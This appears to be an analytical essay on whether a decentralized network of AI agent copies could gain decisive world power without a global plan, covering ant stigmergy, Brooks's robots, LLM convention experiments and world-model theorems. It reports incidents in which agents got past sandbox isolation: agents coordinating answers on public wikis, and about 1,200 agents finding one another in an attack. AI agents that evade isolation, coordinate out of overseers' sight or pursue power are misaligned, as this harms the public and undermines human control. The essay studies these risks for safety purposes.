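# Whether a decentralized AI network needs a global plan to gain decisive power

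## What the question asks, and where a plan could be

A decentralized AI network is a group of AI agents that work without a central controller. Each agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that observes part of the world, chooses an action and carries it out. One trained model can run as thousands of copies (also called instances) at once, and each copy typically sees only its own surroundings, such as one code repository, one customer's files or one conversation. The question is whether such copies, if they came to share a harmful aim, could take control of the world without a global plan. A global plan is a representation of the whole undertaking, with its steps and their order, that guides what the parts do.

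One view is that capability can emerge from many agents combining. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) argues that general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of lesser agents with complementary skills. The agents might form groups that resemble firms, or trade in something like a market, where prices coordinate them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists "emergent collective agency" among the dangers of open agent networks, in which a population acquires capabilities or goals that no single member has. If that is right, many local actions could add up to a seizure of power, even though none of them looks like a step toward one.

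The opposing view is that taking power is a long-horizon aim, meaning it takes many dependent steps over a long time, and something has to work out their order. If the ordinary agents don't, the network will need an orchestrator, an agent that divides the task, assigns the parts to others and combines the results, which would make the network decentralized in name only.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a network can lack a planner and still follow a plan.

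### Decisive power

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for technological and other advantages large enough to allow complete world domination. Decisive power is the corresponding outcome, in which an actor has enough control over the world that no remaining opponent could reverse it. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that the threshold depends on the situation, because a technology that would have allowed world domination in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also require much more than the ability to destroy, because the holder may have to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones.

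Historical cases show how hard the line is to draw. Readers debated several of them in the comments on KatjaGrace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book. One reader proposed the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where a few hundred men defeated empires of millions. Others answered that disease and local rebels were responsible for much of the Spanish success, and Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI could have local allies too. Another proposed case was the United States just after it built the first atomic bombs. A sceptic pointed out that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of a large part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942.

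KatjaGrace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world by that route, any small group inside it would have found this hard. This bears directly on networks, because power of that kind belongs to the whole group and depends on its members' cooperation. Wealth alone does not meet the definition either. In the same discussion, Paul Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets taken by force than to get away with stealing the world's resources.

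The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, fell far short of this bar, even though about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found one another on a message board (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

### Why copies of one model

A human conspiracy has to find, persuade and train its members, but copies of an AI model need much less of this. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that an operator can copy an AI system exactly, including its memory, and can start, halt and restore copies at will. The copies all start with the same tendencies from training, though different instructions and experiences can later make them behave differently.

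The number of copies could also become very large. In the same report, Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly growth factors of about 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for the efficiency of algorithms to get 11.25, which they round down to 10. After ten years at that rate, ten billion copies could run for every one that can run today, which is more than the number of people alive. They add that larger models or AI research may absorb much of the extra computing power, which would lower the number of copies.

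None of this guarantees that a population of copies stays decentralized. Human organisations build deep hierarchies partly because people communicate slowly. Copies can exchange information much faster, so a single AI executive could talk to every member. Genewein and colleagues treat centralized and decentralized collectives as equally serious possibilities. They also leave open whether near-identical agents would gain much from working together, since much of the collective intelligence of human groups comes from specialisation.

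### Brooks's robots

The best-known engineering argument for acting without a central plan comes from the robots Rodney Brooks built at MIT in the 1980s and early 1990s. Most researchers at the time divided a robot's control system into three parts, as Gat recalls in *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998). A sensing system turned sensor readings into a world model (information for predicting the effects of actions), a planning system used the model to make a plan, and an execution system carried out the plan.

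*A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) divides a robot's control system into layers, each of which connects sensing to action and produces a whole behaviour by itself. Inside the layers, simple modules pass small messages to one another without a common clock. A higher layer can override a lower one by suppressing its output, while the lower layer keeps running. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) explains that a suppressing message replaces any other message on the wire for two clock ticks, or about 0.08 seconds on most of the robots. The higher layer must therefore keep sending messages to stay in control. If it stops, the lower layer's messages get through again.

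Allen, the laboratory's first robot, had three layers:

- The bottom layer avoided obstacles. Every sonar reading counted as a push away from the object, with a strength proportional to 1/d² for an object at distance d. The robot added up the pushes and, if the total was large enough, moved in the resulting direction. A separate reflex halted it when something was right in front.
- The middle layer made it wander. Every ten seconds or so it generated a random heading and added this to the pushes from obstacles.
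- The top layer explored. It looked for distant places and steered towards them, overriding the random heading. Obstacle avoidance kept knocking the robot off course, so this layer tracked the distance actually travelled and sent corrections.

Brooks's robot Allen could cross a room full of moving people without a floor plan. Brooks argued that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and contains every detail, and the robot only has to sense it appropriately and often enough. This works only if whatever matters to the task is there to sense. David Kirsh, an early critic, objected that much of what people do depends on things that are absent or still to come.

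In *Intelligence without Reason*, Brooks (1991) rejected a central model, meaning the traditional symbolic descriptions and explicit goals stored in the machine, but he allowed partial models that serve a particular behaviour. Readers often thought he denied that robots need any representation of the world, a criticism he called invalid. He also said that his systems could keep internal state and need not be purely reactive. A reactive agent responds to present conditions without predicting where a sequence of actions will lead. The top layer of his robot Allen was not reactive, since it chose a goal and then went there. Brooks's 1986 list of levels of competence included building maps and, higher up, making plans to change the world.

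A later robot, Toto, had a model without a centre. Each landmark that Toto recognised got its own small module, linked to the modules for neighbouring landmarks. When someone pressed a button to send Toto to a place, activation spread from that place's module along the links, and the robot followed it. Toto could find its way with this map, although no part of the robot held the whole route. In *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, the philosopher Müller (2007) concludes that Brooks's systems have as much or as little representation as traditional AI, and that the difference is the rejection of central control. That seems right, and the rejection of central control is the part of Brooks's work that matters for networks.

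### From one robot to a network

Allen was already a small population of modules that ran side by side. None of them saw everything, and none was in charge. If one creature can do without a central model, perhaps a population of creatures can too. Brooks himself imagined a colony of tiny robots that would live on a television screen and keep it clean. The agents don't need bodies, either. In *Intelligence without Robots*, Etzioni (1993) replied to Brooks that an operating system or a database is a real environment for a software agent, and that experiments there are cheap.

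One weakness of the analogy is that a single laboratory designed Allen's modules to fit together, tested them at each stage and fixed in advance which layer takes priority in a conflict. Independent agents have no such arrangement unless somebody supplies it. Brooks did not guarantee that useful behaviour would emerge from simple parts, and in 1990 he still listed getting more than about a dozen behaviour-producing modules to work together as an unsolved problem.

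*Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026) describes an experiment that ran into the same difficulty, in which 25 language-model agents shared a digital canvas. Each agent controlled a grid of 20 by 20 pixels, could see the entire canvas and was told to do something together with the others. In the first, unconstrained phase, every agent drew an elaborate, coherent picture and explained it well, but the canvas as a whole was a jumble. Seeing the whole canvas was evidently not enough for the agents to coordinate. In experiments by Riedl, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* summarises, agents were told to reason about what the others might do, and they settled into stable, differentiated roles that nobody had assigned. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that agents can do some of a central planner's work by predicting what the others will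 do.

### Five places where a plan could be

If everyone gets out of a burning office building without anyone giving an order, it is correct to say that the evacuation had no central planner. But it still had a plan, made years earlier by people who were not in the building during the fire. An architect placed the stairs, and a safety officer worked out the routes, which arrows on the walls still mark.

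Small changes to the story put the plan in different places. If one person has a radio and directs each floor, the plan is in **one running agent**. In an AI network, that agent is the orchestrator. This kind of plan is the easiest to disrupt, because stopping the agent stops the coordination, at least until another agent takes over.

Suppose instead that every employee has memorised the same route map. Each person now holds the whole plan, so losing any one of them hardly matters. Copies of a model could share a plan in the same way, by learning it in training or receiving it in their instructions. Each copy could also work the plan out separately and, being the same model, reach the same answer. But when conditions change, the plans can stop matching. People who see smoke in the east stairwell will revise their route, and people on other floors will not know that they should.

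In the example of the arrows on the wall, the plan is in **the shared medium**, a place that many agents can read and write. For software agents, this might be a message board, a wiki or a code repository. No agent has to remember the plan if each can look up the next step. Many agents can also write it together, each adding a line, until the medium holds a plan that no agent had in mind as a whole. Erasing or corrupting the medium damages such a plan even if every agent survives.

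A plan can also lie in **the design or training that came before**, like the position of the stairs. Brooks's robot Herbert wandered through offices, picked up empty soda cans and brought them back to where it had started, yet it had no map and kept no internal state for longer than three seconds. It followed rules such as turning left after passing through a door southbound, and it switched to a different set of rules once its fingers had closed on a can. Herbert could retrace its path fairly reliably because Brooks had the rules carefully designed to lead it back. Müller likewise objects that Allen's obstacle avoidance was not emergent, since its makers had built it into the controls.

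This sort of plan can arise without anyone designing it. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes Brooks describing the robots as "patch upon patch upon kludge", adjusted repeatedly until they did what the researchers wanted. Training a language model is more like that process than like drawing up a design. It could reward habits that together amount to a strategy, even if no copy of the model can state that strategy and no engineer intended it.

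Finally, the plan may be **nowhere**. People run from the smoke, and the smoke happens to drive them towards the exits. From the street, this could look just like a well-drilled evacuation. Brooks warned against inferring a plan from such behaviour. Observers thought Herbert was planning paths and building maps, but it did neither. Purposeful-looking behaviour in an AI network is therefore weak evidence of a plan, and the absence of an orchestrator is weak evidence that there is none. The claim that a network needs no orchestrator rules out only a plan in one agent. To claim that it needs no plan at all, one would also have to rule out a plan in the other copies, the medium, and the design and training.

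### Local observation and local knowledge

A local agent acts on what it can observe from its own position. Allen was local in a stronger sense, because it also had no knowledge of buildings, people or sonar beyond what its few circuits did with the readings. Today's systems, by contrast, can already memorise large parts of the internet, as Genewein and colleagues note. A copy of a language model that sees only one company's invoices still has considerable knowledge of how banks detect fraud, how electricity grids fail and how governments respond to emergencies, so only its observations are local.

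The copy cannot know from its training what another copy did an hour ago, whether an opponent has noticed, or which of several possible plans the others are following. It has to learn these things from its own observations, messages, and any shared medium it can read, so a network of very knowledgeable copies can still fail to coordinate.

Still, language models' breadth of knowledge limits what we can infer about AI networks from ants and simple robots. When a colony of simple machines achieves something without a central model, there may be no general model of the world anywhere in the colony. Every copy in a network of language models, however, contains a good deal of one. If such a network carried out a long project with no orchestrator, the result would be evidence that no agent has to direct the rest, but it would leave open whether the project could have succeeded without a world model.

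## Order from local rules: ants, robots and AI agents on a wiki

Argentine ants can settle on a single route even though no ant has compared the routes. They do this by stigmergy, which means coordination through traces that agents leave in the environment and later agents respond to. The zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the word in 1959 to explain how termites build. As an ant walks, it deposits a pheromone, a chemical that attracts other ants, which then deposit more of it and attract still more ants. Because the pheromone is on the ground, an ant can follow a trail without meeting the ants that made it.

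### Ants at a fork

Jean-Louis Deneubourg and colleagues published the classic demonstration in 1990. They gave a colony of Argentine ants a bridge that split into two equal branches leading to the same place. Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues (2012), in *Individual rules for trail pattern formation in Argentine ants (Linepithema humile)*, recount that the ants used both branches about equally at first and then converged on one. Deneubourg's model gives the probability that the next ant takes branch A:

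P(A) = (k + A)^h / ((k + A)^h + (k + B)^h)

Here A and B are the numbers of ants that have already taken each branch, which stand in for the amount of pheromone on it. The constant k sets how much pheromone it takes before the ants' choices stop being random. The exponent h sets how strongly the ants respond to a difference between the branches. According to Perna and colleagues, an exponent of about 2 reproduces the 1990 results, while an experiment with ants in a corridor gave 4.

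If h = 2 and, for illustration, k = 20, then after 30 ants have taken A and 20 have taken B, the next ant takes A with probability 50² / (50² + 40²), or 0.61. Once 60 have taken A and 20 have taken B, the probability is 80² / (80² + 40²), or 0.80. Each ant that follows the majority makes the next one more likely to do the same.

The exponent h determines whether a lead grows. Suppose 60% of the ants so far took A, and so many have passed that k no longer makes a difference. With h = 1, the next ant takes A with probability 0.60, so A's share stays the same on average. With h = 2, the probability is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69, and A's share climbs until nearly all the ants use it. The constant k delays this growth. With k = 20, after three ants have taken A and two have taken B, the next ant is almost equally likely to take either branch. A small lead starts to grow only after about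 40 ants have crossed, and chance determines which branch wins.

Ant traffic responds disproportionately to the stronger of two trails, but Perna and colleagues found that individual ants respond proportionally. They filmed ants exploring an empty arena and estimated the pheromone at each spot from the number of ants that had already walked there. An ant's turning angle was proportional to (L − R) / (L + R), where L and R are the amounts of pheromone on its left and right. When simulated ants followed this rule on a double bridge, about 70% of them still ended up on one branch. This happens because ants wobble as they walk. A slight but steady pull to one side adds up over many steps, while the random wobbles partly cancel out, so most of the ants are on the side with more pheromone by the time they reach the fork. The disproportionate response of the traffic comes from how ants move, so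 the rule each ant follows could not have been inferred from the colony's choice.

This process involves no plan for the route. The ants' habits of marking and following trails evolved, and the experimenters provided the bridge. The task was also easy to get right, because both branches led to the same place and the colony only had to agree on one of them.

### Many cheap robots

Brooks wanted to use the same sort of organisation in space. *Fast, Cheap and Out of Control* (Brooks and Flynn, 1989) proposed exploring planets with many small autonomous robots instead of one expensive rover. Mission planners would hardly dare to send a single large rover onto a slope of loose gravel, however interesting the site. With many rovers of one or two kilograms each, they could accept losing some. Without control from Earth, the robots would also need less communications equipment and could react at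 once instead of waiting minutes or hours for a signal.

Their examples range from the fairly modest to the fanciful. A hundred small rovers might land on the Moon months or years before a crew and pile up soil for radiation protection, working "much as an ant colony". "Gnat robots", each built on a single silicon chip, might hop around Mars for years looking for a particular chemical. A gnat that found the chemical would anchor itself and uncover a small reflector. An orbiting spacecraft would scan the surface with a laser and count the reflections to map where the chemical was common.

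So the orbiter, rather than any robot, would have the map, and human planners would have chosen the chemical and the planet. The robots could do only the searching without central control. Searching divides up easily because each robot's result is useful whether or not the others succeed. If half of the gnats failed, the orbiter would still have a map, though a sparser one.

The robots that Brooks and Flynn had already built support the proposal only in part. Inside Herbert, the can-collecting robot, modules coordinated through the world, much as in stigmergy. One module drove the robot towards anything that looked like a table, without sending a message to the others. Near a table, the can detector was more likely to find something, and it turned the robot to face what it found. The arm then began to search because the robot had stopped moving. Genghis, a six-legged walking robot, was meant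 to show how little central control a robot needs. Of its 57 small control units, 48 were in six identical sets of eight, one set for each leg. However, five units had some central role, and two of these coordinated walking, because the legs had to lift in sequence.

### Conventions among copies of a language model

These ants and robots follow very simple rules. Language models can follow much more complicated ones, but experiments with populations of them have found a similar kind of order.

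Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had copies of the same model play a naming game. In the main experiment, the program paired 24 agents at random, and each agent picked one of ten letters. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. An agent could see the results of its own last five games, but its instructions did not mention that it belonged to a population, and nothing rewarded agreement across the whole group.

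Even so, every population came to use a single letter. Three of the four models got there by round 15, while the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Populations of 200 agents also reached consensus. In a version with two letters, Llama 3.1 agents kept their letter after a match 99.4% of the time and switched after a mismatch 97.3% of the time. Matches therefore led to more matches, much as pheromone attracts ants that lay more pheromone.

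The populations also had preferences that did not show up in a single agent's first move. With the letters Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent without any memory picked M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. By the third game the figure was about 56%, because the agents responded differently to equivalent histories of the two letters. Repeated games enlarged the difference.

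The consensus was not always stable, either. Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other letter, and looked for the smallest share of the population that could convert the rest. It ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the population had settled on. The same mechanism can therefore give a network a firm convention or one that a small minority can overturn.

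A second experiment, in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; revised version in *Science Advances*, 2026), tested how large such a group can be. Each agent started with one of two meaningless opinions, split evenly across the group. The program then picked one agent at a time, showed it a list of all the others with their current opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to follow the majority.

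Most of the models followed it anyway. If m is the lead of the first opinion (its share minus the other's), the probability that an agent chose it was close to

P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)]

The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the others. When 60% of the group hold an opinion, an agent with β = 1 picks it about 60% of the time, and an agent with β = 3.5 about 80%. Physicists use the formula that gives these probabilities to describe a magnet, whose atoms tend to line up with one another. Below β = 1, no shared opinion forms. For a group of N agents to agree completely within a reasonable time, β has to exceed roughly half the natural logarithm of N, which is about 3.5 for a thousand agents.

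For most models, β fell as the group grew, and beyond a certain size the group stopped agreeing. That size was around 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest group tested. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the limit rose steeply with capability, so it is probably much higher for current models.

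This result is easy to overstate. Each agent saw every other agent's opinion, so the agents were not relying on local information, unlike those in the naming game, which saw only their own partners. The task also had no correct answer. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the experiment demonstrated a basic ingredient of cooperation, not an ability to work together on complex tasks. AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* points out that an AI collective can agree unanimously on a bad decision. Some populations also settle on harmful conventions.

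### The wiki

In May and June 2026, AI agents coordinated through a shared medium that no researcher had set up for them. OpenAI was running a test in which each agent worked alone with a web browser in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Each run had five or six rounds, and in every round the agent had to look up a figure on a public statistics website. The questions in a run differed only slightly, and the agent usually waited 10 to 90 minutes for the next one. After the last round, the system destroyed the sandbox, and the agent kept no memory.

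Several runs of the same task took place at about the same time, but some were further along than others, so an agent on its fourth question knew what an agent on its second would soon need. Some agents discovered that a family of small German wikis accepted edits from inside the sandbox, and began posting the questions they had received and the answers they had given. Nobody had asked them to help one another. The main site was a wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years, according to SiliconANGLE.

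Four independent researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, published the edits on 4 September 2026, including the pages the wiki's moderator had deleted. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it, according to Nolan (2026). The record covers only part of what the agents did. Fortune (2026) reported that they had used a dozen other websites, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers kept finding more.

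Even so, the wiki record is unusually informative because it preserves what each agent could have read before it wrote. The main places an agent could look were the page it was about to edit and a feed of the latest edits across the whole wiki. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) used this record in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* to study how much of the agents' behaviour was simple copying. They started from 13,661 edits under 3,099 usernames and kept the 1,201 usernames that had written at least once on a task page, which is a page about one of the test's question sources. Most of the excluded usernames had no test to pass. On the evening of 18 June alone, 753 of them only posted links to a government data set.

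A username corresponds only roughly to one agent, since an agent could change its name and several agents could use the same one. The median username was active for two hours, about the length of one run, and the average one made five edits. The pages lasted longer than that. The moderator eventually deleted almost everything, but half of the deleted pages had been up for about fifteen days or more. Anything that one group of agents passed on to the next had to go through those pages.

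### Three choices, one rule

A newly arrived agent had to choose where to write, what to call itself and how to word its message. De Marzo and colleagues found nearly the same rule for all three choices. The probability that an agent picked an option was close to that option's share of what the agent could see.

Of the 1,201 usernames, 403 made their first task edit by opening a new page, and 798 added to an existing one. When agents added to a page that was new to them, they chose one from the last 100 lines of the feed 89% of the time. A page's chance of being chosen was roughly proportional to its share of those lines, so a page that filled a fifth of them had about a one-in-five chance. The fitted slope was 0.87, where 1 would be exact proportionality. Agents were drawn to a page by its visibility at that moment. Among pages with similar numbers of past writers, a page with ten lines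 in the feed was eight times as likely to be picked as a page with one. Among pages with similar visibility, having a few earlier writers roughly doubled the chance, but additional writers made no difference.

To test whether this is enough to explain the crowding on some pages, De Marzo and colleagues simulated agents that open a new page with probability 0.26 and otherwise pick one of the last 100 feed lines at random. The simulation contains no information about what the pages are for, yet it comes close to the record:

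| Usernames that met on a page | Share of pages, model | Share of pages, record |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| At least 10 | 0.084 | 0.097 |
| At least 20 | 0.028 | 0.031 |
| At least 40 | 0.005 | 0.007 |

Crowds form because every edit moves a page back to the top of the feed, where the next agent is likely to see it. The match is fairly impressive, since 0.26 is the observed rate of opening new pages and was not adjusted to fit the crowds.

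The agents made up names for themselves, such as OpenAIResearchHelperMay08. The 1,201 names contain 4,128 pieces, of which only 256 are distinct. "Open" occurs in 432 names and "Agent" in 295. If two in ten of the latest names contained "Scout", about two in ten newcomers used it too. Recent names counted for much more than older ones, with coefficients of 0.83 for the last 30 names and 0.19 for the 30 before them in a joint fit. The names of a page's earlier authors predicted new names better than the feed did, with 0.64 against 0.37.

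The model for names copies each piece from one of the last 30 names, except that 7% of the time it invents a new piece. It produces 252 different pieces, and its most common piece occurs in 477 names, compared with 432 in the record. De Marzo and colleagues chose the 7% to match those two numbers, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The model also gets the frequencies in between right, which is a better test.

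To study how agents chose the wording of a message, De Marzo and colleagues followed 17 pairs of competing forms. Some were terms coined on the wiki, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round. Others were near-synonyms, such as "deadline" and "horizon", or typographic habits, such as writing CONFIRMED in capitals. The probability of using a form rose with its share on the page, with slopes of 0.94 for coined terms, 0.86 for typographic habits and 0.79 for near-synonyms. When the majority form on the page differed from the majority form in recent edits elsewhere, the agents followed the page 72% of the time.

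Copying was not complete, though. An agent that saw only "#4" on a page still wrote "R4" 5% of the time, and one that saw only "confirmed" still used capitals 14% of the time. The model therefore gives each form a floor, the probability of using it when nobody else on the page has:

P(A) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B) × s

Here s is the share of form A on the page, and μ_A and μ_B are the floors of the two forms. The floors add up to 0.09 on average for coined terms, for which an agent is unlikely to have a habit of its own, and to 0.28 for typography. De Marzo and colleagues say each of their three models has a single free parameter, but this one has two fitted floors for every pair of forms. The model reproduces the main pattern reasonably well. Two uses on the same page were more likely to agree than two uses on different pages, by 0.19 in the record and 0.15 in the model.

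The server did not log what the agents read, which adds uncertainty to all these results. The slopes relate what agents wrote to what was available to them, so if the agents often looked at something else, the true tendency to copy could be stronger than the fitted one.

### What copying achieved

Copying gave the agents a common vocabulary almost at once. A new agent could read "R4" on a page, understand it from the surrounding notes and use it in its own note, without anyone having agreed on the term. Copying also drew agents to a few active pages, so an agent that needed an answer had a good chance of reaching a page where others were posting answers. This helped considerably because each agent had only a couple of hours.

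Copying recent edits gave the agents no way to organise what they had written. When the activity ended on 22 June, the wiki had 3,769 live pages but only 1,022 links between them, and 88% of the pages had no incoming link. Once a page had dropped out of the recent feed, other agents could find it only by guessing its name or scrolling back. The agents could have built an index but never did. Building one would have taken time and mostly benefited agents that arrived later, and copying recent edits could not produce one because there was no index to copy.

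Copying also did not favor good conventions over bad ones. The forms that won were those somebody happened to use first, or while few others were writing. De Marzo and colleagues regard this as the most serious finding for safety, because anyone who can edit the medium can steer the population without access to the models. This would work against the agents as well, since an opponent who posted false answers early enough and in the usual format might have misled many of them.

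The models also leave out the most purposeful part of the episode. They start with agents that are already writing on the wiki, and they take each agent's number of edits from the record. They don't explain why an agent tried to edit a website or why it left answers for others. The analysis of page choice covers only task pages, so it excludes the notice boards where some agents kept links and workarounds. Those boards are the most obvious place to check whether any agents were organising the rest. An agent's name is weak evidence of that, since one that called itself a coordinator may only have copied the word.

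The design of the test also served as something like a plan. OpenAI's test gave agents on the same task the same questions in the same order, so a note from one was useful to another. The agents could write down what had just happened to them without having to work out who should do what, or when.

### One path or a patchwork

Ants on the double bridge end up on one branch, while the agents on the wiki produced pages that were each fairly uniform but differed from one another. Part of the reason is how strongly each ant or agent responds to the more popular option. Suppose again that one option has a 60% share. On a well-marked bridge, the next ant has about a 69% chance of taking it. In De Marzo's laboratory experiment, an agent with β = 3.5 chooses it about 80% of the time. On the wiki, the model for coined terms gives about 59%, if the two floors are equal. A lead therefore grows among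 the ants and in the laboratory, but stays roughly the same or shrinks a little on a wiki page.

Another reason is that the ants all faced the same fork, whereas the wiki's agents wrote on 679 task pages and responded mainly to the page they were on, so each page had its own history. A stronger response would have made each page more uniform, but would not by itself have made the pages match. The naming game produced a single convention partly because the program kept mixing the pairs, so no group could keep a letter of its own.

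It is not clear why agents followed the majority so strongly in the laboratory and only proportionally on the wiki. The laboratory agents saw only a list of opinions, whereas the wiki agents were busy with a test, and the underlying models were different. The difference matters for a network that has to act as one. A patchwork of terms is good enough for a vocabulary, since an agent can read "R4" on one page and "#4" on another. But if the agents had to choose a single time or target, a patchwork would mean they had failed to coordinate.

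## Do long-range aims require a model of the world?

An ant at a fork responds to pheromone already on the ground, and an agent on the wiki could help others by writing down what had just happened to it. Taking power would depend much more on things that are absent or have not happened yet, such as how a government will react to a step the network has not yet taken. Roboticists and their critics have long disagreed about whether a system can handle such things without a world model, and since 2025 there has been a partial mathematical answer.

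### What the present can show

In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991), Kirsh questioned Brooks's claim that about 97% of human activity needs no concepts. A concept, in Kirsh's sense, lets a creature recognise the same thing in different situations and consider it in hypothetical ones. Having concepts requires less than having a world model. Someone who recalls a similar case or leaves a reminder uses concepts, but may not have a detailed model of anything.

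Kirsh began with the strongest case for Brooks and illustrated it with a jigsaw puzzle. The pieces and gaps contain all the information a player needs, and a player who is unsure about a piece can try it. Correct placements never interfere with each other, so the player doesn't need to look ahead. According to Kirsh, an agent can work this way if it can perceive enough cues from where it is, and if the actions those cues suggest have no irreversible bad effects.

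He listed five kinds of activity that don't fit this description:

- dealing with other agents, whose behaviour one often has to predict
- responding to things out of sight or in the future, for example by taking precautions
- following a recipe or advice, or adapting a strategy from another situation
- solving problems, such as how to make room in a refrigerator for a new pot
- creative activities, such as conversation and musical performance

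Many everyday tasks can be done only partly by reacting to what is in view. Someone making tea for guests can pour by watching the cup, but has to think about how many people are coming before putting out cups and boiling water. Kirsh argued that when such wider considerations matter, a creature must remember, reason about what might happen, ask for advice or be "pre-tuned to the future".

The best answer on Brooks's side is probably that behaviour can be tuned in advance to what will happen. A squirrel that buries nuts when the days get shorter need not know about winter, because evolution has already fitted its behaviour to what comes next. Designers and training can do the same for a machine. People can also rearrange a task so that the missing information becomes visible. If every guest put a cup on the tray on arriving, the tea-maker would only have to fill the empty cups, and nobody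 would need to count. Kirsh himself accepted that a machine with a few internal states might cope with a future that follows simply from what it perceives.

These answers work less well against opponents, because the effect of an action then depends on how others interpret it, and the agent has to consider how they would respond to each possible action. Some steps towards power would also be irreversible, so the network could not try them out and take them back, as it could with pieces of a jigsaw. Still, Kirsh's argument is not a proof, since it rests largely on the claim that it is "hard to see" how a creature without concepts could manage.

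### A theorem about capable agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) did give a proof, in *General agents contain world models*, and like Kirsh they argued against Brooks. A theorem that Conant and Ashby published in 1970 supposedly showed that every good controller must be a model of the system it controls. Richens and colleagues object that it shows only, under strong assumptions, that the controller must act deterministically. A controller that did the same thing in every situation would meet that requirement.

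In their own theorem, the world has a finite number of states, and the agent chooses an action in each. P is the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. A world model is an estimate of all these probabilities. The agent is a policy, a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and gives the next action. How the agent was built or trained makes no difference.

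A goal is a series of sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such series. The **goal depth** n is the number of sub-goals in the longest series. For example, if a maintenance robot has to either carry out a ten-step repair or find an engineer and report the fault, its goal has a depth of ten.

The **failure rate** δ limits how far the agent may fall short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

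Theorem 1 applies to an agent that keeps to the failure rate δ on all goals up to depth n, where n is greater than 1. Its policy then determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition that happens half the time (P = 0.5), the formula gives these limits:

| Goal depth n | Largest error if δ = 0.1 | Largest error if δ = 0.9 |
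|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1001 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The error bound of 0.71 is no constraint, since an estimate of 0.5 for a probability cannot be wrong by more than 0.5. But long-range competence requires accurate knowledge even when the agent usually fails. At a depth of 1001, an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one must still have a policy that determines the probability to within 0.07.

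Rare events are an exception. If P is 0.01, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error can be as large as 0.015, which is more than the probability. An agent could therefore be good at goals of this depth without distinguishing a 1% chance of disaster from no chance.

### How the proof works

The proof uses the agent's choices when it is given a series of either-or goals. Suppose a way of picking a lock works with an unknown probability P, and the agent has to make 50 attempts. Its first action commits it to getting either at most r successes or more than r.

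A capable agent will commit to "more than r" when r is very low and to "at most r" when r is very high. It switches near the median number of successes, so if it switches at r = 15, P must be about 15/50, or 0.3. An imperfect agent may switch somewhat too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome produces the whole model.

Each attempt uses two sub-goals, one for trying the lock and one for the result, and the first commitment adds one more, so fifty attempts give a depth of 101. Deeper goals give a better estimate for the same reason that more tosses make it easier to tell whether a coin is fair.

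Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals of every depth, so Theorem 1 guaranteed nothing about them. The probabilities the method recovered were still fairly accurate on average, and the average error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The conclusion seems to hold for agents that are good at most long goals but not all.

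### Agents with only immediate aims

Theorem 2 concerns an agent that is optimal for goals it must achieve with its next action but may be bad at longer ones. No procedure can recover even a rough estimate of the transition probabilities from such an agent's policy, because the agent only has to pick the action most likely to work. It will make the same choice whether two actions' chances of success are 90% and 10% or 51% and 49%.

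This result is the formal counterpart of Brooks's case for reactive robots. It shows that an agent with only immediate aims does not need a world model, though it may still have one. Copies of a language model, for example, largely have one.

Theorem 2 also does not exempt a network whose members each have only immediate aims. If their combined actions reliably achieve long-range goals, the network as a whole could still meet the condition of Theorem 1.

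### Randomness and hidden states

The 2025 proof assumes that the agent sees the complete state of the world and never acts at random. Copies of a language model see only part of the world and usually choose their words partly at random. Cifuentes (2026) removed both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

Randomness makes the estimate less accurate. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and a depth of 101, the largest error rises from 0.07 to about 0.12. The failure rate also has to be below one half, because otherwise the agent could toss a coin between the two options and its choices would reveal nothing.

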